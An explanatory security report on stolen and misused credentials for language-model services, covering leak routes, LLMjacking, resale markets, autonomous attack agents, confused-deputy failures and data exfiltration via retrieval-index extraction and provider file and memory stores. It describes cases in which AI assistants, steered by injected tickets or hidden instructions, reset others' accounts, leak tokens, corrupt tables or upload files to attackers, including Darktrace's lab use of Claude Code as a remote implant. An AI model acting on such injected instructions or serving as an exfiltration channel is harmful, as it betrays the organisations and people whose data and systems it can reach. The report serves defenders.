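# Stolen and misused credentials for language-model services: data theft and damage to connected systems through model outputs

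## Who calls a model service, and what changes when a caller is compromised

A language-model service runs large language models (LLMs) on a provider's computers and sells access to them over the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all offer such services. A customer's software sends a prompt through an application programming interface (API), and the service returns text. The application, person or automated agent that sends the request is called an API consumer. It presents a credential (a key, token or certificate), and the provider bills the account linked to that credential.

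Many organisations also connect the model to document stores, databases and email, so that its output triggers actions elsewhere. A downstream system is any database, program, agent or person that acts on the output or stores it. What a thief can do with a credential for the model service depends a good deal on how the organisation has connected these parts. A customer-support assistant is an example that includes most of these connections.

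### One request, from the employee to the database

Suppose a retailer gives its support staff a language-model assistant. A customer writes in about a missing refund, and an employee opens the ticket and asks the assistant to check the order and fix the problem.

1. The employee signs in through the company's login system, and the application accepts the resulting session as proof of who she is. In a simple design nobody checks a person again after this point.
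2. The application builds a prompt from the retailer's instructions, a list of available tools, the employee's request and the text of the ticket. A customer wrote that text, and nothing vouches for it.
3. The application sends the prompt to a gateway, which is software (or an outside company) that passes requests from many callers to one or more model providers. The gateway accepts the request because it carries a valid key.
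4. The gateway forwards the prompt with a credential for the provider. The provider checks that credential and charges the retailer. Unless the gateway adds her name, the request carries no trace of the employee.
5. The model processes the prompt as one run of text. No check of authority happens here at all. As David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data.
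6. The model's output asks for a search of the retrieval index, a store of documents from which the application adds passages to the prompt. The index accepts the search because it comes from the application's account. The passages go into the next prompt, whoever wrote them.
7. The model returns a tool call, a structured output that asks other software to do something: here, to refund a given order by a given amount. The application accepts it because it came back over a connection the application had opened. That is evidence of which service produced the output, and no evidence of whose wishes the output reflects.
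8. The application runs the refund. The order database accepts the change because the application's service account, a login for software rather than for a person, has permission to make it.

Real systems reorder these steps and repeat some of them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar path with loops between the model, its document stores and its tools. There too, the application executes the tools and the model only produces the plan.

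By step 8 the database has good evidence that the retailer's application sent the command, but no evidence that an employee asked for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such an action as authenticated but detached from the original authorisation. It recommends treating the model's output as one input to the decision about what to allow, never as the decision itself. The assistant above breaks that rule at step 7.

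### What the different credentials prove

Most keys for model services are bearer keys. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving control of a cryptographic key. The service checks whether the key is valid, but not who sent it.

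Bearer keys still differ in the identity they act under. Anthropic's *Authentication* covers personal keys, which act as a named user and stop working when that user loses access, and service-account keys, which act as a non-human identity. An older type belongs to a workspace (Anthropic's unit for separating projects) and isn't tied to a particular user or service account, so it keeps working after the employee who created it leaves. Keys also differ in scope, the set of actions and data that a credential permits. According to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, a key that a user creates at OpenAI has full permissions unless the user chooses narrower ones.

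A cloud role is an identity inside a cloud provider's access system. Administrators attach permissions to it, and software running under the role obtains temporary credentials. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS model service, a role can also generate a short-term key. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, the key lasts for 12 hours or the length of the session, whichever is shorter, and inherits the permissions of the identity that made it. Bedrock keys work only for Bedrock's own actions, and not for its agent operations, according to AWS's *API keys reference*. The role's own credentials don't have this restriction, so if an administrator has also given the role access to storage or databases, a thief who takes those credentials gets that access too.

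Anthropic offers something similar for software that runs on other companies' clouds. With its *Workload Identity Federation*, a program presents a signed identity token from a system the customer already runs and receives an access token that expires in minutes. This is safer than a key that never expires, but anyone who steals the access token can still use it until it expires. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain can undo the benefit.

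A delegated user token lets an application act for a particular person. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) standardises how software swaps one token for another to act on somebody's behalf. In the retailer's assistant, such a token could carry the employee's identity past step 3 to the database.

Administrator keys manage the account. OpenAI's *Admin APIs* cover users, projects, keys, spending alerts and data retention, and an OpenAI admin key works only with these APIs, so its holder cannot send a prompt with it. This restriction gives little protection because an admin key can be used to create other keys. The interface described in OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* can create further admin keys, and OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* directs customers to use the administration interface to create service-account keys, which can have permission to call models.

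Anthropic's *Admin API* cannot create keys, but it can invite a new member with the developer role. Developers manage keys in the web console, so a thief may need only this one extra step to create a key. An Admin API key also gives access to the interfaces for spending limits and rate limits, according to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*. A personal key not tied to one workspace also works on the Admin API, with all of its owner's permissions, so an administrator's everyday key may work as an admin key without anyone realizing it.

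When the wrong person holds any of these credentials, the service still validates it and serves the request. Surapani and colleagues note that an endpoint receiving a static key cannot distinguish the intended program from a compromised one. A failed login leaves an error in the logs, but a successful request with a stolen key leaves a normal entry under the retailer's name. The misuse can be detected only by where the request came from, when it was sent, how large it was and what it asked for.

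### Three attackers

An outsider who has only the retailer's provider key can run models at the retailer's expense until a limit or a person stops him, a practice known as LLMjacking. He can also read whatever the retailer keeps with the provider, which may be more than its staff realise. Under Anthropic's *Files API*, any key with access to a workspace reaches every file in it, with no separation by end user or conversation. Nobody can download an uploaded file, but a key holder can list the files, put one into a prompt and ask the model about it. He can also upload files and permanently delete them.

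He cannot issue refunds, because the order database and the refund tool sit behind the retailer's application, which has separate credentials for them. If he prompts the model to produce a refund call, the output returns to his own machine, which has no refund tool to run it. In this design, a model key alone is therefore of little use for damaging downstream systems. It becomes more useful for that when the retailer lets the gateway or the provider run tools on its behalf, because the same key may then trigger those tools.

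An insider already has authorized access. What an employee can read or change through the assistant depends on whether the application checks her own rights before it acts. If it runs every search under its service account, she may reach other departments' records through a tool that the retailer gave her for answering tickets. Her spending comes out of the application's budget and looks like ordinary work. A developer can do more because he can create keys or connect an unregistered script to a shared key. Surapani and colleagues call such unregistered automations shadow agents, and note that downstream systems may receive only a generic key, so the action can't be attributed to anyone. They also treat an insider who issues credentials far broader than the job needs as an adversary.

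Malicious code inside the application is the worst of these cases. It might arrive in a software package that the retailer's developers installed in good faith. It can read every ticket, retrieved passage and answer that passes through the application. It can use the model key up to the application's spending limit. It can also use the index and database accounts, so it can write refunds without involving the model. It can change the prompt before it reaches the model, or change the answer before it reaches the employee, who would then act on text that the model never produced.

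Some of the usual precautions do little against an attacker whose code runs inside the calling application. Expiry dates limit how long a thief can use a copied key, but code inside the application can request a new token just as the application does. Anthropic recommends restricting each key to listed network addresses, which helps against outsiders but doesn't stop code already running at a listed address.

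### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

All three of these attackers use a credential, whether they stole it, received it or took over the program that holds it. Prompt injection doesn't require one, because the attacker puts instructions into material that a model will read, and the model follows them. In the retailer's case, he is a customer who files a ticket. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email search that returns a message telling the assistant to delete a project folder. A program with permission to delete the folder then does so for the sender.

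Computer scientists called this problem the confused deputy long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write.

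*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition in symbols. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of requester and resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it opens a resource for which

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

The paper's example is an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salary. She is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, and it answers her. She has not hidden instructions in anything the assistant reads. A confused deputy can therefore arise without prompt injection, although prompt injection is now a common cause.

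A real support assistant failed in much this way in 2026. Meta had introduced an AI assistant for account problems in March, and it could reset passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a video circulating on Telegram showed an attacker asking the assistant to link somebody else's Instagram account to a new email address. The assistant then sent that address a code that allowed a password reset. According to the filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. The true number may be lower, since Meta's count could include owners who had reset their own passwords.

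Accounts of the cause differ. A researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security likened the episode to tricking a human support worker. Meta, quoted by SecurityWeek, says the assistant worked as intended and separate code failed to compare the new address with the one on the account. Meta has an interest in clearing its assistant, but its version is more useful to a defender because, had the comparison worked, the reset link would not have gone to the new address, however persuasive the conversation was.

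Sources disagree about whether such failures can be fixed. Hardy thought he could fix his by giving the compiler a reference that both names a file and carries the right to write to it, so that the compiler would never use its own rights to write to a file the user had named. David C argues that this works for an ordinary confused deputy, but that language models are "inherently confusable" and designers should limit what a confused model can do. The two positions are close, because the deputy in the support assistant is the whole application, and most of that is ordinary code. The retailer could run each tool call with the employee's rights instead of the application's. This would block the salary request but not a ticket that asks for a fraudulent refund, since the employee is allowed to give refunds. David C also cites a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and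 Baibhav Bista: a model that is processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. This would stop the fraudulent refund, but it would also stop most of the legitimate refunds that the retailer bought the assistant to handle.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy and token theft as separate threats, which is right for choosing defences, but one incident can involve both. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, describes a support ticket whose text causes an assistant to copy authentication tokens from a production database into a public comment thread. This gives the tokens to an attacker who started with no credentials. Because the assistant used its own account and approved tools, the audit log shows routine operations. Park presents this as a scenario and names no victim. As evidence that others are exposed,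 he cites more than 100,000 downloads of a vulnerable database connector, though downloads don't measure working deployments.

The sequence can also run the other way. A thief whose stolen credential gives write access to the retrieval index could plant a passage there and wait for the assistant to fetch it at step 6. Cancelling the credential would not remove the passage. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a similar attack in multi-agent systems, where a compromised agent with few rights forges a message and an agent with more rights acts on it.

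### Two kinds of harm

Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation without permission. In the support assistant, the data might be the ticket in a prompt, a file in the provider's storage, a passage from the index or a row from the order database. It can leave in the model's answer or in something a tool posts or sends. The retailer keeps its own copy, so nothing appears to be missing.

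Corruption of a downstream system means that a false or hostile output changes a record or what another program or person does. Examples include a wrong refund and a planted sentence in a customer's file that next month's prompt will include. Park gives a more drastic example, in which a ticket causes the assistant to encrypt every email address in a customer table with a key that only the attacker has. This does harm even if no data leaves the system, and revoking a credential does not repair it, because the altered rows stay in the table until somebody finds and restores them.

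## How credentials are stolen and what thieves do with them

The chance that somebody steals a model credential depends mostly on where the credential has been. If a developer accidentally publishes a working cloud key, experiments with decoys suggest that a stranger will try it within minutes. The odds are much harder to estimate for a key that has stayed inside the organisation, because outsiders see less evidence of thefts from laptops and internal servers. AWS reports that exposed long-term credentials are the top entry point in the incidents its customer response team sees, but this ranking doesn't measure how often thefts happen.

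### Where thieves find keys

Many leaks begin when a developer types a key into a program to test it and later publishes the program with the key still in it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one way attackers gained access was by using valid credentials they found in public repositories on GitHub, where many developers keep their code.

Keys also leak through container images, which are packaged copies of programs with everything needed to run them. Developers share millions of these images on registries such as Docker Hub. Each image is a stack of layers, so a key that a developer deletes in one layer can remain readable in the layer underneath. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) covers 337,171 images from Docker Hub and from 8,076 private registries, and 8.5% of the images contained secrets. Most of the secrets were private keys,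 which servers use to prove their identity. There were at least 52,107 of these, compared with 3,158 API secrets, nearly all of which were for cloud providers. The counts are from 2023, so they give little idea of how many model-service keys are in such images today.

Thieves also get keys from configuration files. A web application often reads its keys from a file on the server, and a wrong setting can make the server send that file to anyone who requests it. A wrong setting can also expose files in cloud storage. In November 2025, Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an attacker who found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and gained administrator rights less than ten minutes after getting in.

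AI tools save keys in well-known places on a developer's machine, where malicious code can easily find them. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the FakeGit campaign, in which roughly 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories spread malware. More than 800 posed as add-ons for AI agents to get listed in public directories of such tools. Malicious code can also arrive through a library the developer already uses. Amazon has linked a North Korean group to several compromises of popular packages on NPM, the main registry for JavaScript code (Moses, AWS Security Blog).

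Gateways attract thieves because one break-in can yield the keys of everyone behind them. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on a gateway that ran the LiteLLM software, a deployment of the retrieval platform RAGFlow and a Kestra workflow system. The intruders got in in different ways, but in each case they tried to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the victim's computing power. Some attackers want computing power rather than the model. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on attackers who used such gateways to mine cryptocurrency.

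Some thieves trick employees into giving them access. They can build a web page that imitates a provider's console or poses as a new AI tool, and invite an employee to paste a key into it. Others get the user to approve access instead of handing over a key. Moses describes how APT29, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence, used compromised websites to send visitors to pages that deceived them into authorising the attackers' devices. The login system then issues a genuine session because a real user approved it. The share of thefts that involve this kind of deception is uncertain, and decoy servers can't measure it because they have no employees to deceive.

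### What happens to a key in a public place

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 copies of an ordinary web-server Docker image on eight registries over four months. Each copy contained decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. They advertised none of the images, yet the AWS keys were used for more than 140,000 calls from over 5,000 internet addresses (reported in Markovic 2026, *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*).

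The first 100 images all went to Docker Hub. The fastest call using an AWS key from these images came 7.86 seconds after publication, and the median was 51 seconds. Bots had used 93% of the AWS keys within five minutes and all of them within fifteen. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis conclude that, for practical purposes, a key is compromised as soon as it is published. Docker Hub's download counter runs five or six minutes behind, so an owner who watches it will usually be too late.

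The bots almost never ran the software. The researchers had hidden alarms in each image that would go off if anyone started it. None went off in the first round, and three did among the 200 images of the second. The bots apparently watched a list of new images, picked out the layers most likely to contain credentials and searched only those. When they found an AWS key, they almost always used it first to look up which identity it belonged to, and requests from about half of the addresses stopped there.

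The keys for AI services lasted longer. The OpenAI keys were used in small bursts after each upload and then hardly at all for several weeks. About a month after the last upload, somebody sent 143 requests through a single key in under 24 hours and emptied the account. The requests used more than 18 million input tokens (words or parts of words), or about 126,000 per request. That is the length of a novel, which looks more like an agent or a document-processing job than a person typing questions. Somebody used up the credit on the Anthropic keys in one day, after the researchers updated the images on day 8.

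Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis speculate that thieves sold the working keys, which then sat idle until a buyer used them. A thief saving keys for his own use would leave the same pattern. Either way, someone may already have a leaked key even if it shows no unusual activity for two weeks.

All the drained keys were unrestricted. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to consume tokens. The researchers infer that the scanners can distinguish restricted keys from unrestricted ones. This suggests that restricting a key may help protect it, but the thieves in this experiment also had unrestricted keys to choose from, and might try harder if they found only restricted ones. The result also covers only calls that consume tokens.

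*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that followed stolen cloud credentials to a model service. hrbrmstr, a pseudonymous security researcher, runs a fleet of decoy servers with Glenn Thorpe. The servers offered configuration files containing canary credentials, which look like ordinary AWS credentials but raise an alarm when used. The credentials were tied to a role whose policy denied every action of any value.

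On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo collected seventeen sets of these credentials. Within ten seconds it was trying them on Amazon Bedrock, where it made nineteen calls to the cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family. AWS refused all nineteen. Other machines rented from Google's cloud did the same until 3 September, and the decoys gave out 52 sets in total. The requests falsely identified themselves as coming from AI companies' web crawlers, to get past filters that allow those crawlers. The machines also requested files where Claude Desktop and several coding assistants store their keys, so the operator was looking for AI keys as well as cloud ones.

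hrbrmstr offers three explanations for the Bedrock calls. The thief may have been testing the credentials before selling them, or he may have wanted cheap model use for himself. He may also have been finding out what else the role could do. The experiment can't separate these, because the policy stopped every thief at the first useful step. A second operator with the same kind of credential ignored the models and checked whether it could send email and text messages, making 34 calls in one second. A cloud credential has several markets, and language models are only one of them.

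*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes fourteen decoy servers run by Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection to providers of AI models. The decoys looked like misconfigured model servers and gateways, open to anyone. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were for inventory information, such as which models were available. Another 7.5%, from 1,362 addresses, were attempts to find secrets and configuration files. Only 630 addresses sent requests to use a model.

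Much of that use was testing whether the servers worked properly. The most common prompts were versions of a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with the numbers changed each time to catch servers that gave canned replies. One client sent the same multiplication 6,408 times and asked for an answer beginning with "ROUTER_OK", which suggests an automated gateway was checking whether a free source of answers still worked. Visitors needed no stolen key for any of this, so Vectoral's numbers describe how many people are searching and can't be converted into a rate of key theft. The same caution applies to Pillar Security's count for Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign against exposed AI systems. The company's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine.

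Organisations can reasonably plan as if any key in a public image, or in a file that can be downloaded from a web server, is stolen as soon as it appears there. None of these experiments measures how likely an organisation is to leak a key, which depends on its developers and tools.

### LLMjacking and the resale trade

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* says the company's own research team coined the term "LLMjacking". The term dates from a Sysdig report of May 2024, which Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* summarises. In the attack Sysdig reported, the attackers exploited a known flaw in an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole cloud credentials from the server. They then tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's account.

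Sysdig also found a script that checked credentials against ten AI services. Wiz, another cloud security company, notes that such scripts tested keys and permissions without running any real prompts, probably to avoid detection. Sysdig also found traces of a reverse proxy, a program that passes customers' requests through a pool of accounts without showing the customers the credentials. The attackers intended to sell access while the account's owner paid.

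The main parts of the trade existed in 2024, and losses have grown since. Sysdig's best-known figure from that year, more than $46,000 a day, was a worst-case estimate that assumed an attacker used Claude 2 up to its quota in several regions. By November 2026, Mandiant had seen actual charges exceed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). In one case that Sugue describes, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second.

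The range of possible victims has also grown. Sysdig's later definition covers exposed endpoints as well as stolen credentials. In several of Mandiant's cases, the thieves switched on model services that the organisation had never activated. A company with no AI project can therefore receive a large AI bill if it leaks a cloud credential with enough permissions.

According to Google, some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys and resell access. One attacker stayed ahead of the victim's controls by creating service accounts, using them briefly and deleting them, while watching the billing page to see how much he was costing the victim. Revoking a single key would not have stopped him, because he could create new identities.

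One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while shifting almost $1 million of costs to a single victim. At that price, a seller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn what the victim was charged. A thief with no costs can profit from far less, so the trade can survive on prices unrelated to the damage. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, names another service with the same price, Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys. Customers also take a risk, since whoever runs the gateway can read their prompts.

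A low price alone doesn't prove theft. Pogorelec reports that a reseller called CloseRouter listed the Chinese model GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, against $1.12 from the official service. But GLM's weights are public, so anyone can run it on rented servers. A similar discount on a closed model would be more suspicious, though it wouldn't prove theft either, because Lenhard describes a market that uses bulk-registered accounts as well as stolen keys.

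Some buyers may want access for distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts and trains another model on the replies, so that the second model picks up some of the first one's abilities. Providers can limit or ban an account that behaves this way. Stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts get around this by spreading the requests over many customers and hiding who is sending them. The provider loses most, because a competitor is copying its product. The owner of a stolen key pays the bill and may have to explain to the provider why its account was breaking the rules. The owner would find it hard to tell distillation from any other LLMjacking, since both produce many requests and a large charge.

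### Agents that run on stolen keys

In the autumn of 2026, investigators found thieves using stolen model keys to steal more keys. In most of these cases the thieves used ARTEX, an open-source framework that connects to any language model and automates the steps of a break-in. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer of ARTEX published it in August and later removed it, but copies and variants still circulate. The FBI warned on 13 November that some intrusions with ARTEX had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

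An agent of this kind uses many tokens, which someone has to pay for. The attackers were stealing keys for AI models and using them to power their own agents, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Pirater pour survivre*. Amazon learned this when the agents contacted MadPot, its worldwide network of decoys. Between 3 October and 5 November, Moses writes, the decoys captured requests containing the agents' operating memory, in effect the working notes of the campaigns. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) adds that the agents searched GitHub, NPM and PyPI, the main registry for Python code. They also tried and failed to fake an identity check. Amazon has moderate confidence in a link to a Chinese group.

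Agents that run on stolen credit may put small companies at greater risk. A thief who has to search for keys himself and pay for his own tools may not find a small company's test account worth his time. Such an agent searches at almost no cost to its operator, and any working key it finds lets it search for longer.

State-linked groups use the same software. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, its names for a Chinese and a North Korean group, among those that have abused ARTEX. Microsoft found that ARTEX sped up work they already did, including reconnaissance and attacks on credentials. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes how attackers used a related tool to search for credentials and break into AWS environments, then mapped the victims' infrastructure and got into sensitive resources.

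Criminals can also buy a ready-made agent. Pogorelec describes MONST3R-AI, which a seller on a restricted forum advertises as an autonomous tool for finding security holes. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a budget cap and a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but the number comes from his own dashboard, and Bitsight, the security company that studied the forum, could not verify it. However well the tool works, the budget cap matters to defenders because a thief who spends a little on each of many keys may never trigger the alarm that spending $100,000 in a day would.

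Amazon's decoys caught a more complete attempt, described in research it published on 3 December. Amazon had disguised one decoy as a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI agent read the server's list of tools and took 348 milliseconds to pick the one that returned cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions over 12.7 minutes, including mapping storage and user accounts. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) gives Amazon's estimate that attempts against AI systems rose by about 800% in six months. The estimate counts attempts that reached decoys, so successful thefts may have grown faster or slower.

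### Is data theft rare, or only hard to see?

Investigators of LLMjacking have mostly counted tokens, calls and charges. They have much less evidence of thieves using model keys to take data, perhaps because thieves seldom do it or because victims seldom notice.

There are good economic reasons to think that thieves rarely use stolen credentials to take data. A thief whose bot finds a key in a container image knows little about the key's owner and doesn't need to know more, because computing power is worth the same whoever pays for it. A reseller can start selling that power within the hour. Documents take longer to turn into money, because somebody has to read them, decide whether they matter and find a buyer.

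Investigators' observations agree with this. Once the thieves in the Stony Brook experiment began to use an AI key in earnest, they spent its entire balance. Google describes the ultimate aim of LLMjacking as making money from the models and taking over resources. A thief who wanted to read a company's files for months would have good reason to avoid running up a bill that quickly gets his access revoked.

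But data theft may also go unnoticed. LLMjacking often comes to light because of the bill, and a thief who lists a workspace's files and asks a model to summarise the interesting ones might spend less than the retailer's support assistant does in a morning. His requests would also look normal in the log. Mandiant's figures come from incidents in which it found LLMjacking techniques, so they would not include a thief who took documents but did not steal computing power.

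The decoys also could not show whether thieves wanted documents, because they offered credentials and free model use but no document archive. Even so, some visitors showed interest in more than computing power. On Docker Hub, Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis gave some images bland names and others names that hinted at sensitive infrastructure. The second group drew more than twice as many downloads per image. Those downloading them could have been looking for better credentials or for confidential material.

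In real intrusions, the two kinds of theft can be close together. The attackers in Google's report used their first foothold to gain wider permissions and look for more targets and credentials. In the November 2025 intrusion that Sysdig observed, the attacker had taken over 19 AWS identities by the time he abused Bedrock. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, the public storage where he found his first credentials was meant to hold material for retrieval. He could have copied that material before sending any prompts. The stolen computing time is easier to document because AWS meters it.

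Whether data theft is rare or just undetected probably depends on the credential. With a bare model key in a workspace with no stored files, theft is more likely to be rare than undetected, because a thief has little to take. With a cloud role, a gateway's master key or a key to a workspace full of documents, the lack of reported data theft is weak evidence that it is rare, because attackers have had the access and their victims had no bill to alert them.

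A huge charge also doesn't show what happened earlier. If thieves sell keys, as the Stony Brook researchers suspect, the person who checked a key and the buyer who emptied the account a month later may have wanted different things, and only the buyer left a charge that the owner would notice.

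## How data leaves through a model service

An attacker can use a model service to get documents out of an organisation in several ways. Some require a stolen key or an ordinary employee's login, but for others the attacker only has to put text where a model will read it. Most of these routes use connections that the organisation has already approved, so blocking unfamiliar destinations does little to stop them.

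### Questions to a retrieval index

Anyone who can question the retailer's support assistant can extract some of the text in its retrieval index, and a patient attacker can rebuild a large part of the index by asking many questions. This requires a login to the assistant or a stolen session. A model provider key alone isn't enough, because the index is behind the retailer's application. An attacker with a credential for the index itself can copy the documents directly, without using the model.

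*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the attack in general terms. The index is a set of passages $\mathcal{D}$, and the attacker wants a part of it, $\mathcal{D}^* \subseteq \mathcal{D}$. He sends a sequence of queries over $T$ rounds. Each query must make the search return the passages he wants and make the model repeat them in its answer. He also wants to avoid queries so strange that a defence stops them.

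To retrieve the passages they want, attackers exploit the way the index searches. The software turns each passage and each query into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Some attacks change a query word by word until its embedding moves towards those of the wanted passages. Others, including CopyBreak and IKEA, compose whole paragraphs for the same purpose. A paragraph of normal prose is probably harder to notice in a log than a string of odd words.

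Early research showed that chatbots could leak stored data. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) reports a 100% success rate against custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own instructions and files. An earlier attack used ChatGPT's tool for running code to get these files, but the 2024 attack needed no tool. The success rate is the share of chatbots that leaked stored data, and a leak can be far smaller than the full set of files.

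Later in 2024, researchers began trying to extract the entire document store. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) describes a fully automatic attack that starts with no knowledge of the store's contents. It uses the passages already received to choose its next questions and moves away from topics that keep producing the same material.

Some arithmetic shows why repetition costs an attacker so much. Suppose an index holds $N = 10{,}000$ passages and each question brings back $k = 5$ of them. If no passage ever came back twice, he would have half the index after 1,000 questions. If each question returned five passages at random, the share he could expect after $q$ questions would be

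$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{q}$$

He would then need about 1,390 questions to cover half the index and about 6,000 to cover 95% of it. Real questions probably cover less than random ones, because they cluster around a few popular topics.

*SNAPRAG* (November 2026) describes an attack that addresses this problem. It computes its queries without using a second language model, and steers each new query towards parts of the index that earlier ones have not reached. It needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than existing attacks to extract half of an index, and recovered up to 96.9% of the contents within a fixed number of queries. In tests on five targets with active defences, it was the most effective attack on four, with extraction rates between 50.7% and 96.3%.

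*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) extends extraction to indexes that combine images with text. All these studies measure what a determined user can extract, but not how often anyone tries.

In the logs, the attack looks like a series of questions. An employee who typed 30 questions a day would need more than two months of working days to send 1,390, while a script that sent one every second would finish in 23 minutes. The script is easy to notice, but the employee is much harder to catch because each question may look reasonable and only the range of topics is odd.

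The best place to stop the attack is the search. If the application searches with the employee's own access rights, she can extract only what she could already open. This doesn't stop an insider who is allowed to read the documents but not to copy them in bulk. Opening 5,000 customer files one by one might attract attention, but if she asks the assistant about them, the document store's log shows only the application's service account, and the retailer can't connect the searches to her unless the application records who asked. A daily limit on each person's questions and retrieved passages would also slow her down, though it has to be high enough for the busiest honest employee.

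### Files and memory on the provider's servers

A thief whose key gives access to a customer's files at the provider can question the model about them. He can also upload data to the same storage to get it out of the customer's network.

Darktrace's *Living off the AI*, published in November 2026, describes a laboratory test of this idea. Darktrace sells security software that looks for unusual behaviour on networks, so it has an interest in attacks that other defences miss. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already compromised a developer's machine. The machine had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, installed, and the developer's tools had left Claude credentials on it (Zorz, 2026, *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*).

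The researchers used memory stores, which are collections of text files where agents keep notes between sessions. They created a store with three files. The agent used one file to report that it was running, read its next job from the second and wrote its results in the third. The operator, working from elsewhere, read the results and wrote the next job in plain English. He could give the agent an objective and let the model work out the steps, because the researchers had turned off the prompts that normally ask a person to confirm each action.

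The operator sent nine jobs. The agent mapped a simulated company network and found employee names and a password on an open file server. It tried the password with 190 possible usernames until it found the right account. It used that account to download a 1 GB file, then split the file into three pieces and uploaded them to Anthropic's Files API.

The attack exploited no flaw in the Claude platform, and Darktrace has not seen anyone use it outside the laboratory. An attacker who controls a developer's machine already has many ways to send files out, but this one is harder to notice because every job, result and upload goes to the address that the coding agent contacts anyway. A monitor that records only destinations would show nothing unusual. Measuring traffic volume gives defenders a better chance of detecting the theft, because even a prompt as long as a novel is only about half a megabyte.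 But coding agents resend much of the same material at every step, so a busy developer's legitimate traffic could also add up to hundreds of megabytes a day.

Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, told Zorz that his team had tested only one platform. The memory feature is specific to Claude, though OpenAI has an equivalent of the file upload. He also thinks it matters which services a credential can reach and whether the customer can see what somebody writes to a store. In the test, a standard API key gave access to memory stores, but OAuth credentials did not. The researchers could also create a store in a workspace even if the organisation didn't use the agent service that memory stores were built for. An organisation that doesn't use memory stores could therefore treat the appearance of one as a warning.

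Willison's weblog describes a related route that PromptArmor, a security company, found in January 2026 and that required no stolen credential. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could contact only a short list of internet domains. The list was meant to stop hostile instructions from sending a user's files to a stranger, but it included Anthropic's own API. In PromptArmor's demonstration, hidden instructions contained the attacker's API key. The agent used that key to upload the files it could access, and they arrived in the attacker's account.

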